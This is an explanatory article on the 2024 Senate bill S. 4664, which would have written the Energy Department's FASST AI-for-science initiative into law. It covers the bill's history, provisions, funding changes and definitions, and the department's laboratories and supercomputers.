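# The Department of Energy AI Act of 2024 and the attempt to write the FASST initiative into law

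## The Energy Department, its laboratories and the FASST plan

The Department of Energy AI Act (S. 4664) was a United States Senate bill to write into law the Energy Department's plan to build artificial intelligence for science and national security at its own laboratories. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, an independent who chaired the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, introduced the bill on 10 July 2024. The department had announced the plan two months earlier as Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology, or FASST. The senators wanted to advance American leadership in AI using the department's existing laboratories and staff, according to *Murkowski, Manchin Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Advance Department of Energy AI Research* (Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski, 2024).

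The bill never became law. The reported text of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) shows that the committee replaced the entire original bill with a rewritten one. This version went to the full Senate on 21 November 2024, the last entry on FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Department of Energy AI Act*. The Senate did not vote on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

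The department was already doing much of what the bill described. Its laboratories trained their own AI models, and it was testing other models for security risks under a presidential order. This raises the question of what each provision would have added as law.

### From the Manhattan Project to 17 laboratories

The Energy Department traces its origins to the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build an atomic bomb. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to a short history by the department. It left behind large, secret research sites that became the first national laboratories. Congress argued over whether soldiers or civilians should control them, and settled the matter in 1946 by creating a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's scientists needed particle accelerators and other machines so large that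 only the government could build them, so the government did, and a network of laboratories grew up around the machines. By the early 1970s, according to the department's *History* of its science office, the laboratories had also become a base for advanced computers and large shared instruments.

The department's role in energy beyond nuclear power dates from the oil shocks of the 1970s. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and in 1977 it merged the weapons work, the research and various energy programs from around the government into a new cabinet department. The 1977 act kept the management of the weapons laboratories separate from that of the others. Congress separated them further in 1999 by creating the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous body inside the department that is responsible for nuclear weapons.

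That history explains why the department has supercomputers. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and the NNSA has since had to judge by experiment and simulation whether aging warheads would still work. The opening findings of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), as introduced, cite the resulting weapons-simulation program, which has both classified and unclassified machines. The open-science laboratories run supercomputers of the same class and let outside researchers use them.

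The Department of Energy has 17 laboratories. The under secretary for science and innovation manages 13 of them, and the head of the NNSA oversees three, according to the department's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024). The NNSA's three are the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. The remaining laboratory, Savannah River, belongs to the department's environmental clean-up office. Ten of the 13 come under the Office of Science, which conducts most of the department's basic research and had $8.24 billion to spend in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024).

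The government owns the department's laboratories, but contractors run all of them except the National Energy Technology Laboratory. UChicago Argonne, LLC, for example, manages Argonne National Laboratory outside Chicago. The arrangement dates from the Manhattan Project, when officials wanted to control the bomb material but have academics and industrial firms do the work. Across its laboratories, weapons plants and clean-up sites, the department has more than 95,000 contractor employees, compared with about 15,700 federal ones.

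The contractor-run laboratories are legally "federally funded research and development centers". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that such a center exists to meet a special long-term need that neither government staff nor ordinary contractors could meet as well. It gets more access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, than a normal contract allows. That access matters a good deal for AI because anyone who tests a company's model for knowledge of nuclear weapons has to handle both the company's secrets and the government's, and few institutions can do that.

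The laboratories also produce data. The department has 34 user facilities, which are large instruments on which outside scientists can book time. They include accelerators, powerful X-ray sources, neutron sources, and centers for genomics and nanoscience. The bill's findings, where its sponsors make their case, call the department's store of open and classified data a "unique asset" for developing advanced AI. They don't mention that experimental data comes in whatever form suited the experiment, and that someone has to organize it before a model can learn from it. The department's own plan for FASST began with that work.

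### The FASST plan

FASST grew out of the laboratories themselves. Well over a thousand researchers took part in seven workshops in 2019 and 2022, and the second round led to a long report by Carter, Feddema and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*. The report lays out six ways of using AI in research:

- surrogate models, which learn to imitate a slow physics simulation and then give approximate answers much faster;
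- foundation models, meaning large models trained on broad data, to draw scientific knowledge together;
- inverse design, where a scientist specifies the properties of a material and the software looks for a material that has them;
- the design, prediction and control of complex engineered systems;
- robotic laboratories that choose and run their own experiments;
- AI that writes and maintains scientific software.

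Carter and colleagues call for a major AI initiative on institutional as well as technical grounds. They argue that most of the dramatic progress in AI was coming from companies and defense programs, whose aims only partly match the department's. Companies were also hiring away the laboratories' computer scientists, and other countries were building rival supercomputers. The new language models had shown abilities that nobody properly understood, which the report treats as a scientific problem suited to the department's resources. Three of the six lead authors came from open-science laboratories and three from weapons laboratories, so the plan had support on both sides of the department from the start. All six also worked for institutions that stood to receive the money, so the report is better read as a proposal than as an outside assessment of need. A second workshop report, *AI for Energy*,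 followed in 2024. The bill as introduced would require the department's strategic plan to be consistent with both reports.

David Turk, the deputy energy secretary, announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exposition in Washington. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* reported that he asked the audience to imagine something like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry". Helena Fu, who directed the department's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, said it would not necessarily be the kind of language model that recommends a holiday or helps with an essay.

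A commercial chatbot learns largely from text that people have written and is meant to be useful to almost anyone. A FASST model would instead learn from the output of instruments and simulations, and would help specialists in one field predict how a material or a plasma behaves. The department already had a small example, a battery material it had developed with Microsoft that uses 70% less lithium. Fu added that FASST would take on problems that companies would not or could not invest in, including the national-security missions.

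At the end of that month, Rick Stevens, who led computing at Argonne and was one of the workshop report's six lead authors, presented rough numbers to a departmental advisory committee in what he called a sketch of a plan. FYI's *‘AI for Science’ Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024) summarizes the presentation. Stevens listed 11 possible foundation models, covering subjects from particle physics to the electric grid, and suggested that a further model might combine their output for work across disciplines. Each model would take around 100 people to develop and evaluate, and the whole effort would need about 2,000 new staff. Training could "completely consume" the Office of Science's two largest computers, so the department would need more of them if other research was to continue. The models might have to serve some 200,000 researchers a day. Stevens said the government should do this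 work because the laboratories had talked to the companies, which were interested but could not afford it. This was one planner's view of the market in mid-2024, and he did not give a cost estimate.

Divyansh Kaushik, a vice president at the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies, told Axios that FASST was arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative yet. But he thought it would need tens of billions of dollars over five years. He also worried that if the department alone housed the models trained on classified data, adversaries would have a single target, and an intruder might extract classified information from the model itself.

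The department published a roadmap on 16 July 2024, six days after Manchin and Murkowski introduced their bill. It promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems", in the words of the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The plan has four parts:

- **AI-ready data.** The laboratories would convert the data from their instruments into a form that a model can train on.
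- **Computing.** The department would build a new generation of AI supercomputers that use less energy for the work they do.
- **Trustworthy models.** Researchers would train foundation models for science and security, and would also study how large models behave and how to make them safe.
- **Applications.** Scientists would adapt the models to particular problems, such as new battery materials, the running of the electric grid, and fusion.

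The bill as introduced divides its program into the same four parts as the roadmap, in the same order. Since the bill came out first, the senators' staff and the department were presumably working from a shared outline.

Despite the confident July announcement, FASST was still only a plan that autumn. In a September 2024 notice seeking public comment, the Department of Energy called it a "proposed" initiative. The department asked basic questions: which data to prepare first, whether to release scientific models openly when a rival state could also download them, and what should guide its red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to draw harmful output from it. The public had until 11 November to reply, six days after the presidential election.

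### What Executive Order 14110 had told the department to do

The red-teaming had a separate origin in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 to give agencies across the government tasks on AI. Section 4.1(b) set the energy secretary's main safety task (Federal Register, 2023). The secretary had 270 days to develop a plan for AI model evaluation tools and for AI testbeds, which are facilities for testing technologies under controlled conditions, and then had to carry it out "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations".

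The order required the tools, at a minimum, to assess whether an AI system could generate outputs that might amount to nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to account for "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do, so that a test would not be out of date as soon as the next model appeared. The secretary also had to develop guardrails that reduce these risks, and could do the work only to guard against them. The secretary was to consult AI companies, academics, civil society and independent evaluators where appropriate.

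Section 4.1(b) of the order required the energy secretary to be able to test AI models, but it did not require companies to hand them over, so the department needed their agreement. Section 4.2 required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government, through a system run by the Commerce Department.

The 270-day deadline was 26 July 2024. That day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) listed the Energy Department's testbeds and evaluation tools among the completed tasks. This was the administration's own assessment, and the entry gives neither the number of models the department had tested nor the results. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* does, however, describe dedicated AI testbeds at seven laboratories,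 ranging from single processors to systems with hundreds of nodes, some of them cleared for classified data. Teams at the laboratories were already using them for red-teaming.

The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, along with the other orders and memoranda in a list of 78 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation ended the instruction to the secretary, but the department kept its machines and its general power to do research, and some of the work continued. In November 2026 the web address that had carried the FASST plan led to the Department of Energy's *What is Super Intelligence?*, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The page still lists testbeds and adversarial testing against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but does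 not mention FASST.

### Initiative, authorization and appropriation

As an initiative, FASST was a decision by the executive branch about how to use the people and money it already had, together with a request for more. An administration can start an initiative without a vote in Congress, and the next one can drop it the same way. This is also true of the Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science effort that the White House (2025) launched by executive order the following year. As Stevens told the advisory committee, the Biden order gave the department a mandate for what FASST set out to do, but only within existing funds.

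Codifying an initiative means putting it into statute. If the bill had passed, the energy secretary would have had a legal duty to run the program. A later president could not have ended that duty by executive order, because Congress would have had to repeal the law.

Under the bill as introduced, $2.4 billion a year "is authorized to be appropriated" for five years. An authorization of this kind permits Congress to fund a program up to a stated sum, but the money itself must come from an appropriation, a separate law that different committees write. According to the department's corporate overview, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $67 billion for research but did not appropriate it, whereas the 2021 infrastructure law gave the department $62.4 billion in actual funding.

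FASST itself had only a budget request from the department, for $455 million in fiscal year 2025. Axios described this as starting money for FASST, but FYI describes it as the request for AI-related projects in general, 53% above what the department spent in 2023. By FYI's account, roughly $300 million of it would have continued work at the 2023 level, and the new money was small compared with the cost of 2,000 staff and another generation of supercomputers.

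Congress can appropriate money for a program without first authorizing it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the national laboratories operate under the department's general authorities to maintain laboratories and conduct research, rather than under the statutes that named them. Congress could therefore have funded AI at the laboratories without passing S. 4664, and passing the bill would not have guaranteed funding.

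## What the bill would have required and paid for

The law already required the Energy Department to run an AI program when Manchin and Murkowski introduced their bill. Congress created the program in a defense act of 1 January 2021 (15 U.S.C. § 9461). That law requires the energy secretary to run a "cross-cutting research and development program" in AI and to fund research on topics including large simulations, computing hardware designed for AI, standardized datasets, and trustworthy AI, which covers explainability, bias, safety and robustness. The secretary must also make the laboratories' supercomputers available for this research, upgrade them, and add new computing where AI research requires it. Universities, companies, nonprofits and the national laboratories can all receive funds.

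The department could therefore already legally do most of what S. 4664 would have ordered. The bill would have made that work compulsory and extended it to the nuclear-weapons side of the department. The introduced text of July 2024 also authorized $12 billion for the work. The reported text, which the Energy committee sent to the Senate that November, kept nearly all the duties but removed the funding authorization.

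### The central program

Section 4(a) of the Senate bill, as introduced, would have given the energy secretary 180 days from enactment to establish "a centralized AI program" for the department's missions. The program would have had the four components of the FASST roadmap: data, computing, models and applications. For data and computing, the secretary would have prepared training datasets and acquired computers.

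Only the models component has its own deadline, three years from enactment. By then the secretary would have to do five things:

- develop the mathematics, computer science and engineering that "frontier AI" needs;
- develop "best-in-class" foundation models for open science and for national security;
- deploy AI that helps to predict and counter threats to infrastructure and energy security, nuclear proliferation, and biological and chemical threats;
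- start research across the department on AI risks, reliability, safety and alignment, which the bill defines as the field that "aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions";
- develop ways to release open scientific models responsibly and to keep classified ones secure.

After three years, Congress could check whether the department had trained a foundation model, but it would be harder to judge whether the secretary had developed enough "innovative concepts" in applied mathematics.

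The applications component is more loosely defined. The secretary would adapt the models to particular scientific, energy and security problems and give students experience with frontier AI. The secretary would also work with companies, universities, other agencies and friendly international organizations.

The 2021 law does not mention foundation models, but it does not prevent the department from building them. Its research topics include "assurance, verification, validation, security, and control", which could include alignment research, although the law does not use that word. The main difference is that S. 4664 would have required the secretary to produce working models by a certain date, while the 2021 law requires the secretary only to award grants for research projects on certain topics.

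The bill also covers more of the department than the 2021 law, which requires the secretary to coordinate seven named offices. The NNSA is not one of them, although the secretary may add "any other relevant office". S. 4664 defines the department as including the NNSA and requires models for national security, so the weapons laboratories would have been part of the program from the start.

Congress has since restricted the NNSA's AI research spending. Starting in fiscal year 2026, the U.S. Code section *Appropriate scoping of artificial intelligence research within the administration* allows the NNSA to spend that money only on its own nuclear security missions. Other parts of the department may still run a national-security AI program. If S. 4664 were law today, the central program could include the weapons laboratories, but the NNSA's budget could not pay for the program's general science.

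The Senate bill would have kept the 2021 program and required the new one to be "consistent with" it. The secretary would have had to run both a cross-cutting AI program and a centralized one, with no rule for dividing the work between them. The House bill, the U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), took a tidier approach and would have rewritten the 2021 program itself.

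Section 4(a) also calls for a strategic plan that covers short-term goals, long-term goals and the resources needed. It sets no deadline for the plan and does not require the secretary to send it to Congress. The plan must agree with the laboratories' two workshop reports, and that requirement has no end date. Unless Congress amended the law, a secretary revising the plan in 2028 would still have been bound to research directions that laboratory staff wrote before FASST existed. The department did not need a statute to write a plan, since it had written its own FASST roadmap without one.

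### At least eight research centers

Under section 4(b), the secretary would choose laboratories "on a competitive, merit-reviewed basis" to run at least eight AI Research and Development Centers. Only the national laboratories could apply, but universities and companies could join a center's team. The bill sets no date for the choice.

Each center's chief executive would be a director employed by the host laboratory. At every laboratory but one, the director would therefore work for a contractor rather than the government. Each center would set one central research goal and draw up a roadmap for reaching it within seven years. The secretary would have to keep the centers from duplicating one another's work and settle conflicts between them.

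Competition would have been limited, with 17 possible applicants for at least eight awards. The text does not stop one laboratory from winning twice. The committee's changes would have spread the money slightly more widely. The reported U.S. Senate text requires the secretary to consider "geographic diversity" and at least one center to concentrate on the work of the department's renewable, fossil or nuclear energy offices. Both instructions apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a secretary with a good reason could have departed from them.

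There is some tension between a centralized program and eight or more centers with their own directors and goals, but it might not have mattered much. Rick Stevens of Argonne had outlined 11 models in different fields, each with about 100 staff, and a center could have taken on one or two. The arrangement would have suited a single very large model less well, because that would have needed most of the department's AI computing and many of its best people.

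The department could have opened such centers without the bill. The 2021 law lets it fund a national laboratory or a consortium that includes one, and it has general powers to run research at its laboratories. But Congress had recently used a statute to authorize centers of this kind. Helena Fu, who ran the department's emerging-technologies office, told the Energy committee in September 2024 that a quantum law had authorized the department's five quantum research centers. Her testimony is in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research* (2025), the printed record of a hearing on this bill and two others. The bill would have set a minimum number of AI centers by law, so that a later secretary could not close the network or shrink it to two or three favored laboratories.

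### Partners and security

Section 4(e), which set the rules for running the program, would have required the department to apply the research-security rules that Congress passed with the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 and to build cybersecurity into all the AI work. The secretary would also have had to "seek to establish partnerships" with companies and nonprofits in each of the four components, while protecting any information that the partners and the department shared. Because the secretary only had to seek partnerships, approaching companies and failing to reach agreement would have met the requirement.

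Most of this was already possible too. The 2021 law lets the secretary accept money from companies and give money to them for joint AI research, but forbids giving a donor "any special consideration" in return. S. 4664 does not repeat that ban, although the requirement of consistency with the 2021 program might have carried it over.

Industry had reason to support the partnership clause. At the September hearing, Manchin entered into the record a letter of support from AMD, Arm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and Micron. These companies design or make processors, memory and supercomputers, and could expect the program to buy many of their products.

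### Five hundred researchers and a yearly account

Both versions of the bill would require the secretary to "hire and train not fewer than 500 new researchers", with no deadline. The requirement was in section 4(f) of the introduced text, with the education money, and the committee moved it to section 4(a). The secretary would pay particular attention to people from underrepresented groups, and could use training, grants, publicity campaigns about AI careers, and new degree and certificate programs at universities and community colleges.

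The bill does not specify whether a contractor's recruits count toward the 500, although contractors, not the secretary, hire nearly all the researchers at the laboratories. Those recruits presumably would count, since the laboratories are where the research happens. Setting up a degree program at a community college might also bring in recruits, but it takes years, and most of the graduates would go elsewhere.

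According to the bill's findings, the laboratories had more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, so the 500 recruits would have increased their number by little more than 1%. Stevens had estimated that FASST would need about 2,000 new staff.

The department could already recruit, but witnesses told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that it faced competition for staff. Fu said companies were paying "quite a lot more" than the national laboratories. Shaun Gleason, a manager at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, said his laboratory lost many people to American industry, but he could not think of anyone it had lost to another country. He said those who stayed long term cared about the laboratory's mission. Neither version of the bill deals with pay at the laboratories. The money in the introduced text might have helped indirectly, but the reported text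 would have given the department a hiring quota without letting it offer higher salaries.

The yearly report to Congress would have been a clearer gain. In it, the secretary would describe the progress, findings and spending of every program under section 4 and suggest changes to the law. The 2021 law requires only one report, on whether applicants for research funds should have to write statements about ethics or risk. A secretary can report voluntarily, but S. 4664 would have entitled Congress to an account of the spending, which would have been useful because the initiative's money comes out of several budgets.

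### An office that was already open

Section 8 would have created an Office of Critical and Emerging Technology inside the department, although the office had already existed for seven months when the senators introduced the bill. The sponsors acknowledged this, and the Office of Senator Lisa Murkowski listed the provision as one that "formally authorizes" the office. Taylor (2023), in *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office*, reported that it opened in December 2023 with Fu as both its director and the department's chief AI officer. President Biden's AI order had required the office. *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), a set of Department of Energy slides for a departmental advisory committee, quotes the order's instruction to set up an office to "coordinate development of AI and other critical and emerging technologies" across the programs and laboratories.

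The bill would have written the office into the 1977 act that organizes the department. Its staff would look for gaps in American competitiveness and security in fields such as advanced computing and biotechnology. They would use the laboratories to respond quickly to "technological surprise", give the laboratories a larger part in national science policy, and advise on the risks of new technology, including deliberate misuse. The secretary would appoint the director, who would need suitable professional experience but not the Senate's approval.

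The bill would have required the secretary to send Congress an action plan within 180 days of enactment and update it every two years. The plan would have covered the department's current investments, its shortcomings, and its planned spending on each critical technology over the next five years. Congress would have learned more from this plan than from the FASST strategic plan, because the action plan had a deadline and a budget projection and the secretary could not have withheld it from Congress.

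The office's position in the department would have limited its authority. The director was supposed to work "across the entire Department", but the office would have sat under the under secretary for science and innovation, who does not manage the weapons laboratories. The bill gave the director no authority over the National Nuclear Security Administration, only a duty to "closely collaborate" with it. The version reported by committee added the applied energy offices to the list of collaborators.

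Section 8 would mainly have protected the office from a change of administration. After President Trump revoked the Biden order, the department no longer had any instruction to keep the office, and a secretary could close it or merge it into another by an internal decision. Under section 8, closing it would have taken an act of Congress. The bill would not have protected the office's budget in the same way, because neither version authorized a sum for it. The $2.4 billion a year in the introduced text covers only section 4.

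### How $12 billion became no figure at all

The two texts differ most in what they promise to pay for.

| | Introduced text, July 2024 | Reported text, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| FASST and the rest of section 4 | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No sum |
| AI research centers | At least eight, each with at least $30 million a year | At least eight, with no minimum funding |
| Education and training | At least 10% of the section 4 money | No set share |
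| New researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 |
| Annual report to Congress | Yes | Yes |
| Critical and Emerging Technology office | Yes, with no sum | Yes, with no sum |
| Screening of foreign visitors to the laboratories | Not included | "Such sums as may be necessary" |

The introduced text authorizes $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. The education share would be $240 million a year, and eight centers at their minimum funding would receive another $240 million a year. The secretary could freely divide the remaining $1.92 billion a year among the computers, the data, the models and the AI risk program.

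The U.S. Code authorized $200 million for the 2021 program in its first year, rising to $262 million in fiscal year 2025, and sets no amount for later years. S. 4664 would have authorized about nine times the 2025 amount every year.

These shares would hold only if Congress appropriated the whole sum, and it often appropriates less. The U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations* permitted $9.54 billion for the department's Office of Science in fiscal year 2024, but the office had $8.24 billion to spend.

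A smaller appropriation would have reduced only the education minimum, which was a percentage, because the center minimum was a fixed amount. If Congress had provided $455 million, the sum the department requested for AI in 2025, eight centers would have required $240 million and education $45.5 million, leaving about $170 million for everything else. Below roughly $267 million, the eight centers would have required more than 90% of the appropriation, and the secretary could have met both minimums only by counting training at the centers toward the education share. The amount authorized for the 2021 program in 2025 was just under that threshold.

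The bill would have authorized funding for five years from enactment, but each center was to receive money for five to seven years, with a possible renewal for five more. Because the secretary first had to set up the program and then hold a competition, even the shortest award would have outlasted the authorization meant to pay for it.

The version the committee approved includes none of this money. Manchin himself, not an opponent, proposed the cut. The replacement text he offered for himself and Murkowski, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute*, omitted the $2.4 billion, the center minimum and the education share. The Senate committee advanced the bill on 19 November 2024, and Manchin reported it two days later.

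The committee did not publish its reasons. Committees usually explain a bill in a written report, but the Senate's list of actions on S. 4664 records that Manchin reported it "without written report".

There are some signs that the sponsors worried about cost. The July announcement from Senator Lisa Murkowski's office described the bill's provisions in detail without mentioning the $2.4 billion, and in it Manchin promised that using existing laboratories would "safeguard taxpayer dollars". At the September hearing he asked repeatedly whether the department and the National Science Foundation were paying for the same work. The November text adds instructions to consider using existing public and private resources and to favor shared tools that could "reduce cost". The sponsors may have concluded that a bill without a price would pass more easily in the last weeks of a Congress, but nothing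 in the public record confirms this.

Including a dollar figure in a bill also affects its official cost estimate. In estimates of other science bills that year, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2024) assumed "appropriation of the authorized amounts". That method would have put the cost of the bill as introduced at up to $12 billion. If a bill gives no figure, CBO has to estimate the cost of the new duties itself. Removing the number would have removed the most obvious target for an objection, though the program would still have cost money.

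Even without a dollar figure, the reported text could have led to a funded program. A law that orders a department to run a program is enough to let Congress fund it, and the text set no ceiling, so the appropriations committees could have given FASST $50 million or $5 billion. The secretary could also have started at once with money Congress had already provided for AI and computing research, if the terms of that money allowed it.

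But a program without a dollar figure has a weaker claim to annual funding, because its supporters cannot argue that an appropriation falls short of a sum Congress has already endorsed. The change also removed the protection for particular uses of the money, so education would have had no reserved share. The reported text would have required the secretary to open eight centers, but the secretary could have given each one only a director and a small budget. If Congress had provided no extra money, funding for the centers and the 500 researchers would have had to come from other research at the same laboratories.

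The only funding the bill still authorizes is for a section the committee added on counterintelligence checks of some foreign visitors to the laboratories. That section permits "such sums as may be necessary" for each fiscal year from 2024 to 2032, although fiscal year 2024 had ended seven weeks before Manchin reported the bill.

### Foundation models that have to be dangerous

Both texts define a foundation model by the same five conditions. The model must be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also be one that performs well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The conditions are joined by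 "and", so a model must meet all five.

Section 4(a) would have required the secretary to develop "best-in-class AI foundation models" for open science. Read literally, the provision requires models for general scientific use that are dangerous or easy to make dangerous.

The senators' drafters took the definition from President Biden's order of October 2023, which used nearly the same five conditions to define a "dual-use foundation model", and dropped the words "dual-use". The order used the definition to identify commercial models whose developers had to report to the government. The danger condition made sense there because it kept harmless models out of the reporting system, but it is odd in the bill, which applied the definition to models that the government was supposed to build.

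The bill's definition of a foundation model also fits the FASST plan poorly in other ways. Fu told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources that the department would train its models on scientific data it could trust, not on the internet. Many of the models in Stevens's sketch were each meant for a single field. A model trained only on fusion experiments might have neither broad data nor a wide range of uses, and it might work well with far fewer than ten billion parameters. Such a model would fall outside the bill's definition even though scientists would call it a foundation model.

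In practice, the definition would probably have done little harm. The secretary's duty covers foundation models "and other AI technologies", so the department could still have built a smaller or safer model that fell outside the definition. Companies whose models met the definition would have had no new obligations. The danger condition is also broad enough that some of the most useful scientific models would have met it, whether or not anyone intended that. A model that can propose new molecules for batteries or drugs may also be able to propose poisonous ones if someone changes its goal.

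The definition of a foundation model makes another part of the bill harder to interpret. The secretary was supposed to ensure that open-science models "are released responsibly". If every open-science foundation model is by definition a serious risk or close to becoming one, responsible release might mean not releasing it at all. The committee made dozens of small changes to section 4, many of them to insert the word "secure", but did not change the definition.

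### "Frontier AI" and the trillion-parameter line

One part of the bill's definition of frontier AI changes as AI advances, and another part is fixed. The changing part covers "the leading edge of AI research that remains unexplored", including models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Read strictly, this excludes every existing model, since none can exceed the most advanced model that exists. The phrase does work as a description of a research goal, which is mostly how the bill uses it, for instance when it calls for computers suited to frontier AI systems.

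The fixed part includes every model with more than one trillion parameters. This was a doubtful marker even in 2024. In January 2021, Google researchers had described Switch Transformer, a model with about 1.6 trillion parameters. It could be that large because it used only a small part of its parameters for each piece of text, which limited the computation needed to run it. The bill does not specify whether to count all of a model's parameters or only those in use at one time, and the two counts can differ greatly for models of this type.

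The department's own laboratories were close to the bill's threshold when the senators set it. Gleason testified in September 2024 that Oak Ridge had worked with AMD and Microsoft on software that could train a trillion-parameter model on Frontier, the laboratory's largest supercomputer. At the same hearing, Senator John Hoeven of North Dakota asked how to measure who was ahead in AI. Fu called the Biden order's threshold, which was based on the computation used in training, "imperfect". She said that size was not always what mattered, and that the department was looking for other ways to judge what a model could do.

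By late 2026, having a trillion parameters no longer indicates that a model is at the frontier. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K2, which has about one trillion parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run a model about that large. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest systems but generally do not publish their parameter counts, so an official would have to ask for the counts before applying the bill's threshold. Because the threshold is written into the text, the bill would continue to cover every model above it, however outdated, until Congress changed the number.

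Little in S. 4664 depends on the trillion-parameter threshold for frontier AI. The bill would not have required anyone to report a model, submit it for testing or obtain a license because it exceeded that threshold. The more practical problem is that the department could have trained a model just above the threshold and accurately called it frontier AI under the statute, even if commercial models were far ahead of it.

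## Computing and data at the national laboratories

The department would need a great deal of data and a very large computer to train a trillion-parameter model. S. 4664 covers training data in section 4(a)(2)(B), computers and testbeds in section 4(a)(2)(C), and shared scientific resources in section 4(d). None of these provisions sets a deadline or an amount, so a secretary could have complied by spending a few million dollars or several billion.

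### Collecting training data and restricting it

Section 4(a)(2)(B) would have required the secretary to develop tools for collecting, generating and distributing AI training data. The secretary would have assembled large training sets from the department's research output and other open science, and data for testing and validating the models. Test data has to be separate from training data because a model can score well on examples it has already seen and still fail on new ones. The secretary would also have written a data management plan for classified and unclassified data, and worked with outside organizations that held datasets needed for the models.

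The committee made the data provision more cautious. The introduced text directed the secretary to identify, curate and safely distribute the department's datasets, and the reported U.S. Senate text adds "restricting" and "securing" them. Neither version gives a test for what to restrict. That is hard to decide for AI training data, because two harmless datasets can reveal something sensitive when combined, and a large training set may combine thousands. The instruction to distribute "sponsored research activities" also makes little sense as written, and the drafters presumably meant the data from those activities.

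The committee also added "synthetic data", which would include the output of simulations. The laboratories can produce large amounts of it. A physicist can run a fusion simulation thousands of times with slightly different settings and use the results to train a surrogate model, but the model learns the simulation's errors along with its physics.

### Testbeds, computers and suppliers

The bill defines a testbed as "any platform, facility, or environment" for testing and evaluating scientific theories and new technologies. It can be hardware, software or a site in the field. A rack of experimental chips, a stretch of power line with sensors on it, and a software environment for attacking a model would all qualify. The department could use a testbed to check the performance, reliability, safety and security of AI models, prototypes and instruments, among other things. It could test a company's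 model as well as its own, but only if the company supplied it, because the definition doesn't give the department power to demand one.

The bill as introduced called only for "early-stage" testbeds, and the committee added "application-stage" ones. Argonne already had an early-stage testbed, where outside researchers can try AI processors from startups such as Cerebras and SambaNova. An application-stage testbed might show whether a model that controls a power grid still works with real switches and faulty sensors.

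Section 4(a)(2)(C) would have directed the secretary to develop energy-efficient AI hardware and software, support both classified and unclassified computing systems, and buy the computers needed to train and run models. Running both kinds of system is expensive. A laboratory can copy open data and software onto a classified network fairly easily, but someone has to review anything that comes back. Classified and unclassified work therefore need separate machines, and staff have to maintain the same software on both.

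The committee added the word "interoperable" to the buying clause without defining it. Interoperability is a real concern because Frontier runs on AMD chips and Aurora on Intel chips, while most AI software is written for Nvidia's. The secretary would also have used the department's screening tools to ensure that purchases came from "trusted suppliers", which the bill also did not define. This screening duty would have covered only procurements under the buying clause, so it might not have applied if a company paid for a machine and let the department share it. The department has since made deals of roughly that kind.

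### Shared benchmarks and robotic laboratories

Under section 4(d), the secretary would "identify, support, and sustain" resources that speed up research across the department. These resources include scientific databases, high-performance computers, and benchmarks and competitions that measure progress in AI. They also include technology that makes training data cheaper to produce, tools for inverse design, and testbeds for AI that controls physical equipment.

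The most unusual item is the combination of AI with automated laboratories. In a cloud laboratory, a scientist sends instructions over the internet and machines at another site do the experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses the results of each experiment to choose the next one. The output is unusually good training data because the laboratory records every attempt in the same format, including the failures, which scientists often leave out of published papers.

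The duty to "sustain" these resources may have been the most useful part. A research grant usually ends after a few years, leaving no money to maintain the database it paid for. But section 4(d) has no budget of its own and does not specify who could use the shared resources or whether they would have to pay.

### The machines of 2024 and the people who could use them

When the senators introduced the bill, the department had the two fastest supercomputers on the TOP500 list, which ranks the world's machines by their speed on a standard problem. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, ran at about 1.2 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), and Aurora, at Argonne, at about 1.0. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, overtook both at about 1.7 exaflops on 18 November 2024, the day before the committee approved the bill.

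El Capitan serves the three weapons laboratories, and its main work is classified. Frontier and Aurora are open to scientists from universities, companies and other countries, who pay nothing if they publish their results. Up to 60% of the time on these two machines goes to the winners of a yearly competition called INCITE. The department awards another 20% to 30% to projects close to its missions, and the laboratories' computing centers hand out the rest, often to newcomers who need to test their software first.

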